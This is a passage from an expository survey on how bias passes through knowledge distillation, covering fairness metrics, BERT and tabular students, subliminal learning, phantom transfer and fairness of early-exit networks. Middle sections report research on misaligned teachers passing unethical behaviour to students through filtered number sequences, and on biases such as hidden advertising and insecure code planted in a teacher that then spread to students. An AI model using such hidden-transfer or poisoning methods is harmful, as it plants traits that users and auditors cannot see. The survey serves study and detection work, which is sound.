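The trend reversed at temperatures of 20 to 40. At 40, the equalized odds difference for smiles was back to 6.05 points, almost the same as without a teacher. The gaps for eyeglasses and shapes also grew. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou attribute the reversal to almost uniform targets. In the example above, the two smiles would have probabilities of 53.7% and 51.2%.

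The loss formula in their paper also lacks the T² multiplier that keeps the teacher's influence from shrinking as the temperature rises, so the labels may dominate training at high temperatures. This would explain why students at a temperature of 40 resemble undistilled models, but not why students kept getting closer to the teacher as the temperature rose to 10. Whatever the cause, the best temperature has an upper limit, which may differ for other models and datasets.

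### Language encoders in 2022

Earlier results for language encoders were less favorable. An encoder, such as BERT, turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) that a classifier can use. In *Can Model Compression Improve NLP Fairness?*, Xu and Hu (2022) reported that distillation consistently reduced toxicity and bias in GPT-2, which generates text. Hessenthaler, Strubell and colleagues (2022) then tested encoders more systematically in *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing* and found that distillation could make them more biased.

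Much of their evidence comes from association tests, which look for stereotypes in the vectors themselves. To test whether a model associates women with the arts and men with science, for example, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) first gives each word w a score:

s(w) = average similarity to arts words − average similarity to science words

The result is an effect size:

d = (average s for female words − average s for male words) / standard deviation of s

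If female words average 0.05, male words average −0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.06, d is 1. A d of 0 means the two averages are the same. Halving every score would leave d unchanged, so a large effect size can come from very small differences in similarity. A related test, SEAT, puts the words into neutral sentences such as "This is a ..." and compares the sentence vectors.

Hessenthaler and colleagues trained three 12-layer BERT teachers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and three more to rate how similar two sentences are. For the first task, they distilled students with one to 12 layers. They measured associations with gender, race, age and illness, and looked for stereotypes in the answers. For example, if "The physician bought a car" is true, "The woman bought a car" may or may not be, so the unbiased answer is "neutral".

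Students with six to 12 layers were often more biased than their teachers. Bias peaked at four layers on most tests. Even smaller students were mostly less biased, but their accuracy fell more sharply.

Even students with all 12 layers were often more biased than their teachers, which size can't explain. However, these students started from random weights, while the teachers started from BERT's pretrained weights. Without an undistilled model of the same size and starting point, the effect of distillation can't be separated from that of the starting weights. Hessenthaler and colleagues plotted averages with 90% confidence intervals, and bias scores varied more than accuracy did, especially among the three teachers, so whether a student looks more biased depends partly on which teacher it is compared with.

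Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Amplifies Gender Bias and How to Mitigate*, looked for the cause of gender bias in DistilBERT. They repeated its training with 30% of the original text and varied the number of layers. Students with fewer layers had higher SEAT scores for gender, with a correlation of −0.82. All of these models were distilled, so the comparison tests the effect of size, not of distillation.

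Ahn and colleagues then removed parts of the training loss, which has three terms. One makes the student match the teacher's probabilities, one makes its output vectors point in the same direction as the teacher's, and one trains it to fill in missing words without the teacher's help. Removing the vector term lowered the average SEAT score only slightly, from 0.992 to 0.960. Removing the probability term lowered it to 0.670, while the average score on a set of language tasks fell from 76.7 to 75.2. They concluded that matching the teacher's probabilities increases gender bias.

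The individual tests make this conclusion less certain:

| Stereotype and words used for gender | All three terms | Without the probability term |
|---|---|---|
| Career and family, names | 1.236 | 1.093 |
| Career and family, pronouns | 0.499 | 0.292 |
| Math and arts, pronouns | 0.907 | 1.153 |
| Math and arts, names | 1.428 | 0.139 |
| Science and arts, pronouns | 0.534 | 0.852 |
| Science and arts, names | 1.347 | 0.653 |

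Almost three quarters of the net drop comes from the math and arts test that used names, but the same stereotype became stronger when the test used pronouns. Each figure is a single value with no measure of spread between runs, so some of these changes may be noise. The model without the probability term still learned from the teacher's vectors, so it isn't fully undistilled.

These results don't directly contradict those of Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, who also distilled BERT into DistilBERT. Ahn and colleagues measured associations after general training on text, while Mohammadshahi and Ioannou measured errors after training for a specific task. A model can associate women with the arts and still classify posts about women and men equally well.

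### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* compared distilled students with their teachers and with undistilled models of the same size, using three runs per setting. It tested image models on the worst-performing group and text models on sentences designed to make shortcuts fail. On these harder tests, distilled students were on average 7.3 points less accurate than their teachers but only 0.7 points less accurate than the undistilled models, so most of the loss came with the smaller size.

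The study's conclusion that distillation can increase reliance on spurious features rests on another measure: the difference between ordinary and hard test results, which was 2.2 points larger for distilled models than for undistilled ones. About two thirds of this increase came from better results on the ordinary tests. For images, though, the harm was more direct. The undistilled model had the higher worst-group accuracy for most combinations of teacher and student size, by as much as 7.5 points. (These averages include models trained with methods to reduce bias as well as ordinary ones.)

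This conflicts with the results of Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, even though both studies used CelebA. The choice of label may explain the difference. In the smile experiment's training data, 51% of younger people and 47% of older people were smiling, so age did little to predict a smile. The 2025 study predicted blond hair, and few of the men in CelebA are blond. A teacher can do well on that task by relying on sex, and a student that matches its scores may learn to do the same.

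Recent work on tables of personal data also gives mixed results. In *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data*, Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) distilled large pretrained models for tables into decision trees and small neural networks. They measured fairness on eight health datasets and repeated each experiment five times. The table shows the results with TabPFN v2.6 as the teacher. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and the AUC figures are averages over a wider set of 16 datasets.

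| Model | AUC | Demographic parity difference (points) | Equalized odds difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.870 | 14.5 | 14.4 |
| Undistilled trees | 0.853 | 14.5 | 16.7 |
| Distilled trees | 0.862 | 13.1 | 12.5 |
| Distilled neural network | 0.782 | 10.8 | 16.2 |

The distilled trees had smaller gaps than both the teacher and the undistilled trees. With two of the other four teachers, though, the distilled trees had a slightly larger equalized odds difference than the undistilled ones. The distilled neural network had a much smaller demographic parity difference than its teacher but a larger equalized odds difference. Tanna and colleagues also trained neural networks without a teacher, but they compared these with the distilled networks only on AUC, which was higher without a teacher. Their results therefore can't show whether the teacher or the type of network widened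 the equalized odds difference.

Distillation can reduce bias by one protected attribute while increasing it by another, even on a single dataset. Dey and Kumar (2026), in *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning*, distilled a 53-million-parameter version of TabPFN into a network with 8,546 parameters to predict high incomes from census records. Accuracy fell only from 85.0% to 84.5%. The equalized odds difference by sex fell from 9.3 to 8.0 points, but the difference by race rose from 43.1 to 49.0.

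The student recognized more of the high earners in individual racial groups, but the gap by race grew because some groups gained more than others. Among Black applicants, the true positive rate rose from 47.4% to 63.2%. These rates match 9 and 12 people out of 19, so three people could account for the whole change. Dey and Kumar used one random seed and tested on 2,000 records. They also trained an undistilled model but reported only its AUC, so it isn't clear whether distillation or the much smaller size widened the gap.

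### Lower bias scores from worse models

A bias score can also fall because the student makes more mistakes. In the loan example, the network approved 90% of reliable borrowers and 10% of unreliable ones in group A, and 70% and 30% in group B. Suppose a weaker student makes half of these decisions at random. It approves 70% of reliable borrowers and 30% of unreliable ones in group A, and 60% and 40% in group B. The equalized odds difference falls from 0.20 to 0.10, but accuracy falls from 90% to 70% for group A and from 70% to 60% for group B. This harm shows up in worst-group accuracy but not in the equalized odds difference.

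This may be why the smallest students in the study by Hessenthaler and colleagues seemed less biased. Researchers have found similar effects with other compression methods. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) studied quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, and traced lower stereotype scores to greater uncertainty in the model's predictions rather than to a real reduction in bias. *UniComp* (2026) found that some models scored better on a fairness test after pruning, which removes some of a model's weights. The test instructs the model to prefer one social group over another, and the pruned models probably scored better because they had become worse at following instructions.

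Some tests can instead overstate a weak student's bias. The sentence test that Hessenthaler and colleagues used counts every answer other than "neutral" as bias. A student that wrongly gives the same non-neutral answer for "woman" and "man" therefore looks biased, even though it treats them the same.

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu and Semenova (2026) tested three language models with 11 compression methods and found that an average bias score could stay stable while stereotyped preferences shifted in opposite directions for different groups. For example, if a model becomes ten points more likely to choose a stereotype about one group and ten points less likely to choose one about another, the average for the two doesn't change.

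## How does bias pass to language models trained on a teacher's text?

Developers usually distill today's language models by training the student on text that the teacher wrote, without using the teacher's probabilities. As *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) describes, the developer sends prompts to the teacher, collects its replies, and trains the student to reproduce them token by token. Google and OpenAI offer such services, so customers can distill a model without seeing its weights.

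A teacher's probabilities can be estimated from many of its replies, though not from a single one. Averaged over many samples, the student's loss is the same cross-entropy used with soft targets, so it passes on the teacher's mistakes in the same way. Suppose a teacher continues "The surgeon said that" with "he" 80% of the time and "she" 20% of the time. A student trained on enough of these sentences learns roughly the same split. A filter that reads one sentence at a time won't catch the bias, because each sentence is harmless on its own.

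Minority viewpoints can also disappear. The surgeon example assumes that the developer samples from the teacher's probabilities unchanged, but a lower temperature makes the most likely answers more common. If a teacher answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" 70% of the time, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 reduces the share of "no" from 30% to 16%. If the student learns this split and then generates training text for a third model at the same temperature, the share falls to 3%. Filtering the training text can't restore a missing view, because a filter only removes text.

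### When a model trains on its own text

*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the case where teacher and student are the same model. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, write short professional biographies, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a mixture of these and human-written ones. Each training set held 3,600 biographies, of which the model had written 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50%. Six types of prompt each built a particular kind of gender bias into the text, and a neutral type gave no cues about gender.

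With every type of prompt, the fine-tuned model became better at recognizing men's professions from their biographies and worse at recognizing women's. It also recommended higher salaries for both sexes, but with nearly every type of prompt, the increase was larger for men.

The neutral prompt is the closest to ordinary practice. With it, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in five of the six professions, so a simple count would have suggested that the data favored women. The researchers then repeated the training over several rounds, with half the data coming from this prompt each time. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, and accuracy eventually declined for both. (In the single-round tests, each model-written biography took the place of a human-written one, so some of the lost accuracy may come from having less real data.)

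The study also offers some evidence about minority viewpoints. Llama answered survey questions on behalf of people from four cultures, and its answers differed more from real respondents' answers for the Arabic and Chinese cultures than for the Portuguese and Spanish ones. A student trained on such answers learns Llama's estimate of what these people believe. When 20% or more of the training data was model-written, the student's stories used more negative adjectives for the Arabic culture and fewer for the Spanish culture.

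The direction of the bias depends on the model. In a larger test on 89,600 biographies, Li and colleagues replaced half of them with biased model-written ones and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Recommended salaries then rose for women and fell for men. They suspect that OpenAI's earlier training for fairness had made the model more sensitive to gender bias, and that the new data increased this sensitivity.

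They also tried blanking out the words that name a group, which helped mainly when only 5% of the data was model-written. They think subtler patterns carry more of the bias at higher percentages.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A student can also acquire a trait from text unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud of Anthropic and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and call it subliminal learning. According to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, they gave a teacher a preference for owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers later named the owl as its favorite animal. The team also used misaligned teachers, which gave malicious-seeming answers. Those teachers' students gave more unethical and dangerous answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad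 associations, such as 666 and 911.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filter had missed some related references. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which ones were linked to a trait.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that much of the signal in a biased teacher's number sequences can lie in how often each number appears. They counted how often the teacher began a sequence with each number, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. Small Pythia students trained on these random sequences acquired 40 to 92% as much of the teacher's preference as students trained on the originals. Larger OLMo students acquired only 5 to 36% as much.

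#### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues saw the effect only when teacher and student were very similar, such as two fine-tuned versions of the same base model. A simplified version of their theory shows why. Suppose both start from the same weights, and a small change d gives the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J·d, where the matrix J shows how each output responds to each weight. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

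η·Jᵀ·J·d

where η is the step size. The dot product of this change with d is η·|J·d|², which is never negative. Whatever the input is about, the step therefore never points away from the change that gave the teacher its trait. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J and this guarantee disappears. The argument covers only one small step and doesn't show how strong the effect will be.

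Tang and colleagues tested the condition with many pairs of models. For each pair, they compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control did, and how much that probability typically rose in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs (points) |
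|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Two sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

By chance alone, the share of runs would rarely exceed about 4%. The effect therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is usually slight without one. Most of these models have only 160 million parameters, so the percentages may not apply to larger models.

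*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, and training a student on numbers the teacher wrote under that instruction shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. When the researchers removed this shift from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, the preference for cats almost entirely failed to transfer. Different models represent concepts along different directions, which would explain why the preference rarely passes between them.

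#### How robust the effect is

Later experiments reproduced subliminal learning but showed that it was sensitive to small changes. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect in the Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one test, a Qwen student was trained with a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. With the same prompt after training, the student mentioned the target animal, a wolf, in 97.9% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. With Qwen's default prompt, it mentioned the wolf in only 0.9%.

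Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. The size of the addition depends on a number called the rank. In their tests, transfer was strongest at middle ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) later found that transfer weakened steadily as rank increased when the learning rate was adjusted separately for each rank. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest possible LoRA addition named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained.

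The effect can also occur without LoRA. Tang and colleagues produced it in a small Pythia model while training all the weights. Feng and colleagues found that full training mainly needs far more data, and they argue that any restriction favoring simple changes to the model strengthens the transfer. If so, a developer can't assume that a light, inexpensive round of fine-tuning is safer.

*Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that fine-tuning on any data can change a model's answers to questions such as "What is your favorite tree?" Without control students, researchers could therefore mistake such a change for a trait inherited from the teacher. The post also notes that in Cloud's experiments, one model passed on a preference for sequoias through numbers but not through code.

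### Social stereotypes in harmless-looking text

It matters more whether stereotypes about people spread in the same way, since a preference for owls is harmless. Researchers often measure such stereotypes with BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about age, race, religion, disability and other attributes. In one question, a Muslim and a Mormon both run from the scene of a crime shortly before a bomb explodes, and the model has to say who planted it. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information. Other versions of the questions include the missing facts.

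In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the ambiguous questions to test student models trained on stories or computer code, after filters had removed every text that referred to the group in question. The bias score is a model's lean toward stereotyped answers multiplied by its error rate, then by 100. For example, a model with a lean of 0.5 that is wrong 40% of the time scores 20. The table shows how much the score changed for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four stereotypes.

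| Training text | Ordinary teacher | Misaligned and biased teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, 3 passes through the data | −3.4 | +21.6 |
| Stories, 6 passes | −6.4 | +22.0 |
| Code, 3 passes | −7.9 | +13.2 |
| Code, 6 passes | −6.9 | +4.5 |

The score rose mostly for the group that the stereotype was about. With stories about unrelated subjects, the score for Muslims rose by 31.7 points, while the average for other religions fell by 3.0. Mathematical text had almost no effect, probably because there are few ways to word a solution.

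Bias fell when the teacher was an ordinary model, which suggests that training on model-written text does not raise bias by itself. But in a separate control, stories from an ordinary teacher raised the bias score by 0.9 points, so a reduction isn't guaranteed.

Transfer was stronger within a model family. Text from a Mistral teacher raised a Mistral student's score by 19.3 points, while text from a Llama teacher raised it by 6.6. An OLMo student's score rose by 13.5 points with text from its own family and fell by 2.7 with Llama's. This fits the results on subliminal learning, but the teachers may also have differed in how strongly they expressed the bias. Testing every teacher with every student would separate the two explanations. Transfer between families still poses a risk, since Llama's text raised the Mistral student's score for the stereotype about Muslims by 23.2 points.

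A student can also show a planted bias more often than its teacher. When Chaudhari and colleagues planted a bias in a teacher for one task, it appeared in 69.4% of the teacher's responses and 76.9% of the student's. The biases they tested included hidden advertising and insecure code rather than stereotypes about people.

### Looking for bias in a whole dataset

Filters can remove slurs, explicit stereotypes and mentions of a chosen group, but they usually judge each text separately. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) looked for patterns across whole datasets. In phantom transfer, as in subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher's hidden preference from its text, but the teacher answers ordinary requests instead of continuing numbers. The preference, for example for Catholicism or the United Kingdom, can pass between model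 families even after filters have removed all references to it.

Jürß and Liò turned each reply into a vector and subtracted the vector of an unbiased model's reply to the same prompt. They averaged the differences over the dataset and listed the 20 topics in a large vocabulary that were closest to the average. They counted a bias as found if any of these topics was related to it.

When the teacher was known and replies from a clean copy of it could be subtracted, the method's results had a correlation of 0.83 with the true biases, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The method found 97% of the biases, with false alarms in 7% of cases. When the teacher was unknown, the correlation was 0.46, and the method found 57% of the biases, with false alarms in 11% of cases. Both correlations come from the best of eight versions of the method.

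The method identifies a topic but not whether the text favors or opposes it, and it sometimes confused New York with the United Kingdom. Each test dataset also came entirely from one biased teacher. A real dataset might contain only a few texts from a biased teacher, which would be harder to detect.

Researchers disagree about how well hidden these preferences are. Jürß and Liò cite earlier work in which no filter reliably found them, but Feng and colleagues report that people and language models can often spot traces of them by reading phantom-transfer data. If Feng and colleagues are right, some of the transfer between model families may come from ordinary meaning in the text that the filters missed.

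Cho and colleagues tried a different check on their own data. It measures how much more likely a text becomes under the model when the suspected stereotype is placed before it, and compares this with the effect of neutral sentences. The check flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It flagged all six datasets with the religious stereotype but only one of six with the gender stereotype. It also requires an auditor to know which stereotype to test for.

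### Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is a large model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its developer, DeepSeek, used it to train smaller models based on Llama and Qwen. In *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning*, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested two of these smaller models on the BBQ questions. They compared them with instruction-tuned versions of the same Llama and Qwen models, which were trained to follow requests without using R1.

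The last column shows how often a model went against the stereotype when it chose a group instead of answering "unknown" to an ambiguous question. A higher figure means less bias.

| Model | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, facts given | Choices against the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 82% | 79% | 56% |
| Llama 8B, distilled from R1 | 90% | 95% | 51% |
| Qwen 32B, instruction-tuned | 93% | 93% | 34% |
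| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 95% | 97% | 51% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the distilled models are more accurate but not less biased. When the distilled Llama model names a group, its answers do follow the stereotype slightly more often than before distillation, but it names a group less often. If every error on an ambiguous question names a group, the share of these questions that get a stereotyped answer falls from 7.9% (18% × 44%) to 4.9% (10% × 49%).

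The Qwen figures suggest less bias after distillation, but they may be unreliable. The instruction-tuned model scored exactly 0% in five of the 11 categories and 100% in another, which would be surprising if each score came from many answers.

These results don't show that the students inherited bias from R1. Wu and colleagues didn't test R1 on BBQ, so its stereotypes can't be compared with the students'. Before training on R1's text, Llama and Qwen had also learned from large amounts of human text, and could have picked up the same stereotypes from it. Hidden patterns would probably transfer only weakly because R1 doesn't share a base model with either of them, but stereotypes written out in R1's reasoning could still pass to the students.

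The comparison models also differ from the students in more than their teacher. They were trained differently and answer without the same long reasoning, and long reasoning can itself introduce bias. On the bomb question, the distilled Llama first wrote that the passage didn't give enough information, then relied on a stereotype and chose the Muslim, so where the reasoning stops can change the answer. To isolate R1's influence, researchers could train the same base model on equally long reasoning from a different teacher, then check whether each student's stereotypes match its own teacher's.

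## Can confidence-based exit decisions correlate with a protected attribute?

Exit decisions can correlate with a protected attribute even if the network never receives that attribute. If confidence at an exit tends to be higher for one group's inputs than for another's, a larger share of that group's inputs will pass the same threshold and exit there. This difference isn't always harmful, since the inputs that continue may get better answers.

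### Where an exit-rate gap comes from

Write C for the confidence at the first exit and τ for the threshold. The exit rate for group g is

P(C ≥ τ | g)

The rule uses only C, but C depends on the input, and the groups' inputs differ. Suppose a company sorts customers' messages into complaints and other messages. The first exit is confident about every message in standard spelling and about none with dialect spellings. If 90% of group A's messages and 60% of group B's use standard spelling, group A's rate of leaving at the first exit is 30 percentage points higher.

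At later exits, the gap between groups also depends on which inputs have already exited. If 70% of group A's inputs and 38% of group B's stop at the first exit, and half of each group's remaining inputs stop at the second, then 15% of all group A inputs and 31% of all group B inputs stop at the second exit. Group B now has the higher rate, even though the second exit stops the same share of the inputs that reach it from each group.

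Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, studied selective classification, in which a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. They proved that the model answers at equal rates across groups at every threshold if and only if confidence is statistically independent of group membership. The proof also covers a single early exit, where the model stops, rather than answers, when its confidence passes the threshold.

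Equal exit rates are much easier to get at one threshold than at every threshold. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.7 for half of group A and 0.9 for the other half, while in group B it is 0.6 for half and 0.99 for the rest. At a threshold of 0.8, half of each group exits early. At 0.65, all of group A and half of group B exit early, and at 0.95, none of group A and half of group B do. You therefore can't use an audit at one threshold to predict the gap after an engineer changes the threshold to save computation.

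The same paper also shows that the exit-rate gap, averaged over every possible overall exit rate, is ½ − q, where q is the probability that a random member of group B has higher confidence than a random member of group A. If q is 30%, group B exits early 20 percentage points less often on average.

Sahoo and colleagues measured such gaps in three image models on the bird photographs described earlier, in which some birds appear against the wrong background. They set the threshold so that each model answered about 80% of the time. When they measured confidence as the difference between the two highest class scores, the answer rate for the least-answered group was 13 to 22 points below the overall rate. When they used only the highest score, the shortfall was 4 to 6 points, but overall error among the answered images rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second dataset, of objects in six kinds of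 setting, using only the highest score raised the error in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. The choice of confidence measure can therefore change the gap a lot, but no measure was better on both datasets.

The researchers also pasted the same birds onto new backgrounds. Switching between land and water backgrounds changed the score difference 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another background of the same type, so the background itself affected confidence. The experiment supports the mechanism, but its groups are combinations of birds and backgrounds, so it can't show how large the gaps are between groups of people.

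### Independence from the label and from the group

Theories of early exit often assume that exit decisions are independent of the true label. In the version that Guo and colleagues use to bound errors on new data, the exit may depend on the input x but not on the label y:

P(exit k | x, y) = P(exit k | x)

Any exit rule based only on the network's outputs satisfies this condition, because the network doesn't have access to the label. For learned exit rules, the two sides of the condition may differ by a small amount ε. The measured values of ε were below 0.02 for confidence-based rules.

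A rule that doesn't use the group g satisfies a matching condition, P(exit k | x, g) = P(exit k | x). But this applies to one input at a time, while a group's exit rate is an average over all the inputs its members send:

P(exit k | g) = Σ_x P(exit k | x)·P(x | g)

The last factor can differ between groups. In the message example, suppose half of the messages are complaints in each group and for each kind of spelling. Whether a message is a complaint then doesn't help predict where it exits, but the gap between the groups is still 30 points.

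Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Weaponizing the Exit* that a malicious provider can also deliberately make exit decisions correlate with a person's demographic group, even when the network's task is unrelated to it.

### Equal exit rates with unequal errors

An invented example shows why exit rates are hard to interpret without error rates. It uses the signed margin from *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020). For a task with two answers, if the model gives its preferred answer probability p, the size of the margin is half the log-odds, ½·log(p/(1 − p)). The margin is positive if that answer is right and negative if it is wrong.

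Suppose the margin at the first exit has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, and inputs exit when its size exceeds 1, which corresponds to a top probability of 88%. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution,

exit rate = Φ(μ − 1) + Φ(−μ − 1)

The first term is the share that exits with a right answer, and the second is the share that exits with a wrong one. The table compares groups A and B in two situations, one where B's inputs are harder and one where a spurious feature points to the wrong answer for most of the group.

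| | Mean margin | Exit rate | Right among those that exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1.5 | 70% | 99% |
| Group B, harder inputs | 0.5 | 38% | 82% |
| Group B, misleading inputs | −1.5 | 70% | 1% |

Because group B's inputs are harder, they exit early much less often than group A's, so the network uses more computation on the group it serves worse. If the first exit needs a quarter of the full computation, the average input uses 48% of the full computation in group A and 72% in group B. An engineer who lowered group B's threshold to equalize the exit rates would remove this extra computation.

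With misleading inputs, the two groups have identical exit rates because the rule uses only the size of the margin. The exit's predictions are as confident for group B as for group A, but those for group B are nearly always wrong. An audit of exit rates or computing time would find no difference between the groups.

### Stopping too soon and waiting too long

Early exit can harm a person by returning a wrong answer that later layers would have corrected. If the last layer is right for 95% of inputs in both groups, regardless of the first exit's answer, this would happen to 6 of every 1,000 people in group A. In group B, it would happen to 63 of every 1,000 if the group's inputs are harder, and to 657 if they are misleading. The exit rule causes the whole difference, since the full network is equally accurate for both groups.

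A person can also wait longer, or pay more, for the same answer when the first exit is already correct but its confidence is too low to stop. In the example, this happens to 242 in 1,000 people in group A and 383 in 1,000 in group B with harder inputs.

How much a delay matters depends on the use. A few milliseconds hardly matter for sorting one photograph, but repeated delays could matter in live captions. Extra computation could also matter to someone who pays for it or runs the model on an old phone.

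*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen et al., 2025) considers a related form of unequal treatment under UK law. In one case, a lender's system withholds uncertain predictions, and a loan officer decides without them. If members of an under-represented group receive uncertain predictions more often, more of them face longer processing and inconsistency between officers. The paper argues that this is a disadvantage under the Equality Act 2010, even though the threshold is formally neutral. This argument depends on moving people into a different decision process, so it applies less clearly to a network that only runs more layers. It would apply more directly to a system that sent uncertain inputs to a slower or more expensive service.

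### Evidence from models that may abstain

Jones and colleagues tested selective classification on five datasets in which a spurious feature predicts the label. They defined each group as a combination of a label and that feature. In CelebA, for example, the models predicted whether someone had blond hair, and blond men appeared in only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. The other tasks were to identify toxic comments, water birds, and fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

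Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on every dataset, but its effect on the worst group varied:

- On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy was below 50% without abstention and fell further as the threshold rose.
- On comments, birds and X-rays, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
- On sentence pairs, it rose from 65% to 75% as the model went from answering everything to answering half. The next-worst group improved much more, from 77% to 95%.

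The X-ray result shows how this could affect patients. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube. It then does worst on patients who have fluid but no tube or other device, some of whom may not have been diagnosed yet. Of the five datasets, only CelebA defines its groups by a protected attribute.

#### Why a higher threshold can lower accuracy

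In the invented example, the odds that an answer with a margin of size m is right are

e^(2μm) to 1

When μ is positive, these odds improve as m grows, so a stricter threshold makes the remaining answers more accurate. When μ is negative, the most confident answers are the most likely to be wrong.

Jones and colleagues proved a more general version, which requires the margins to have a symmetric, left-log-concave distribution. Left-log-concave means that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution curves downward up to the mean. Normal distributions qualify, as do symmetric mixtures of two normal distributions. Under these conditions, accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if the model is right at least half the time when it answers everything, and falls steadily otherwise. This matches the CelebA result, but not all the real distributions were symmetric. For birds and X-rays, the worst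 group sometimes lost accuracy even though it started above 50%.

A group can also fall further behind while its accuracy improves. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compared each model with a group-agnostic reference, which keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers as the model but picks them at random from all the model's right and wrong answers. If two groups' margins have the same log-concave distribution except for a shift, the group with the lower margins does no better than this reference at any threshold, and usually does worse.

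Groups A and B meet this condition when B has the harder inputs. If the groups are equally large, a threshold of 1 keeps about 62% of all right answers and 19% of all wrong ones. If those same shares were kept at random, group B's remaining answers would be 88% accurate. With the threshold they are only 82% accurate, because it removes more of group B's right answers than random selection would.

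The problem largely went away when the researchers trained the models with Sagawa and colleagues' method, which aims to improve accuracy for the worst-performing group. The groups then started with similar accuracy, and raising the threshold consistently helped the worst group, though small gaps remained for birds and X-rays. This suggests that the confidence rule mostly amplifies differences already in the model.

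#### What changes when every input gets an answer

For inputs that stop at the first exit, early exit is mathematically the same as selective classification. The exit rate is the share of inputs that a selective classifier would answer, and accuracy among early exits follows the same theorem. Unlike a selective classifier, an early-exit model also answers the remaining inputs, using later layers.

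The table shows the effect of a stricter threshold in the invented example, again assuming that the last layer is right for 95% of the inputs that reach it.

| | Group A | Group B, harder inputs | Group B, misleading inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 1: right among early exits | 99.1% | 82.2% | 0.9% |
| Threshold 1: right overall | 97.9% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| Threshold 2: right among early exits | 99.9% | 91.5% | 0.1% |
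| Threshold 2: right overall | 96.5% | 94.7% | 65.7% |

With misleading inputs, the stricter threshold lowers group B's accuracy among early exits, as the theorem predicts, but more than doubles the group's overall accuracy. Fewer people exit early with a confident mistake, and the last layer correctly classifies most of those who reach it. The results from Jones and colleagues therefore show that a stricter exit rule can lower accuracy among early exits, but not that it harms the worst group.

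Extra computation helps only if the later layers are better, and it corrects little if they rely on the same spurious feature. A stricter threshold also slows inference for everyone, and raising it may help the worst-served group only slowly if the early layers are very confident about that group. Jones and colleagues studied complete networks, so their experiments don't measure how confident a shallow exit would be. They also left the fairness of unequal abstention rates to future work.

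### Calibration and its limits

A well-calibrated classifier is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Many researchers have tried to improve early exit by calibrating the exits, because overconfidence makes a network stop too soon. *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks* (Meronen, Trapp and colleagues, 2023) found that a standard multi-exit network was confident about many images it got wrong, so it could mistake hard images for easy ones. In an example from *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues, 2024), a network with a threshold of 0.75 stopped at its fifth layer and misclassified a clear photograph of a snake.

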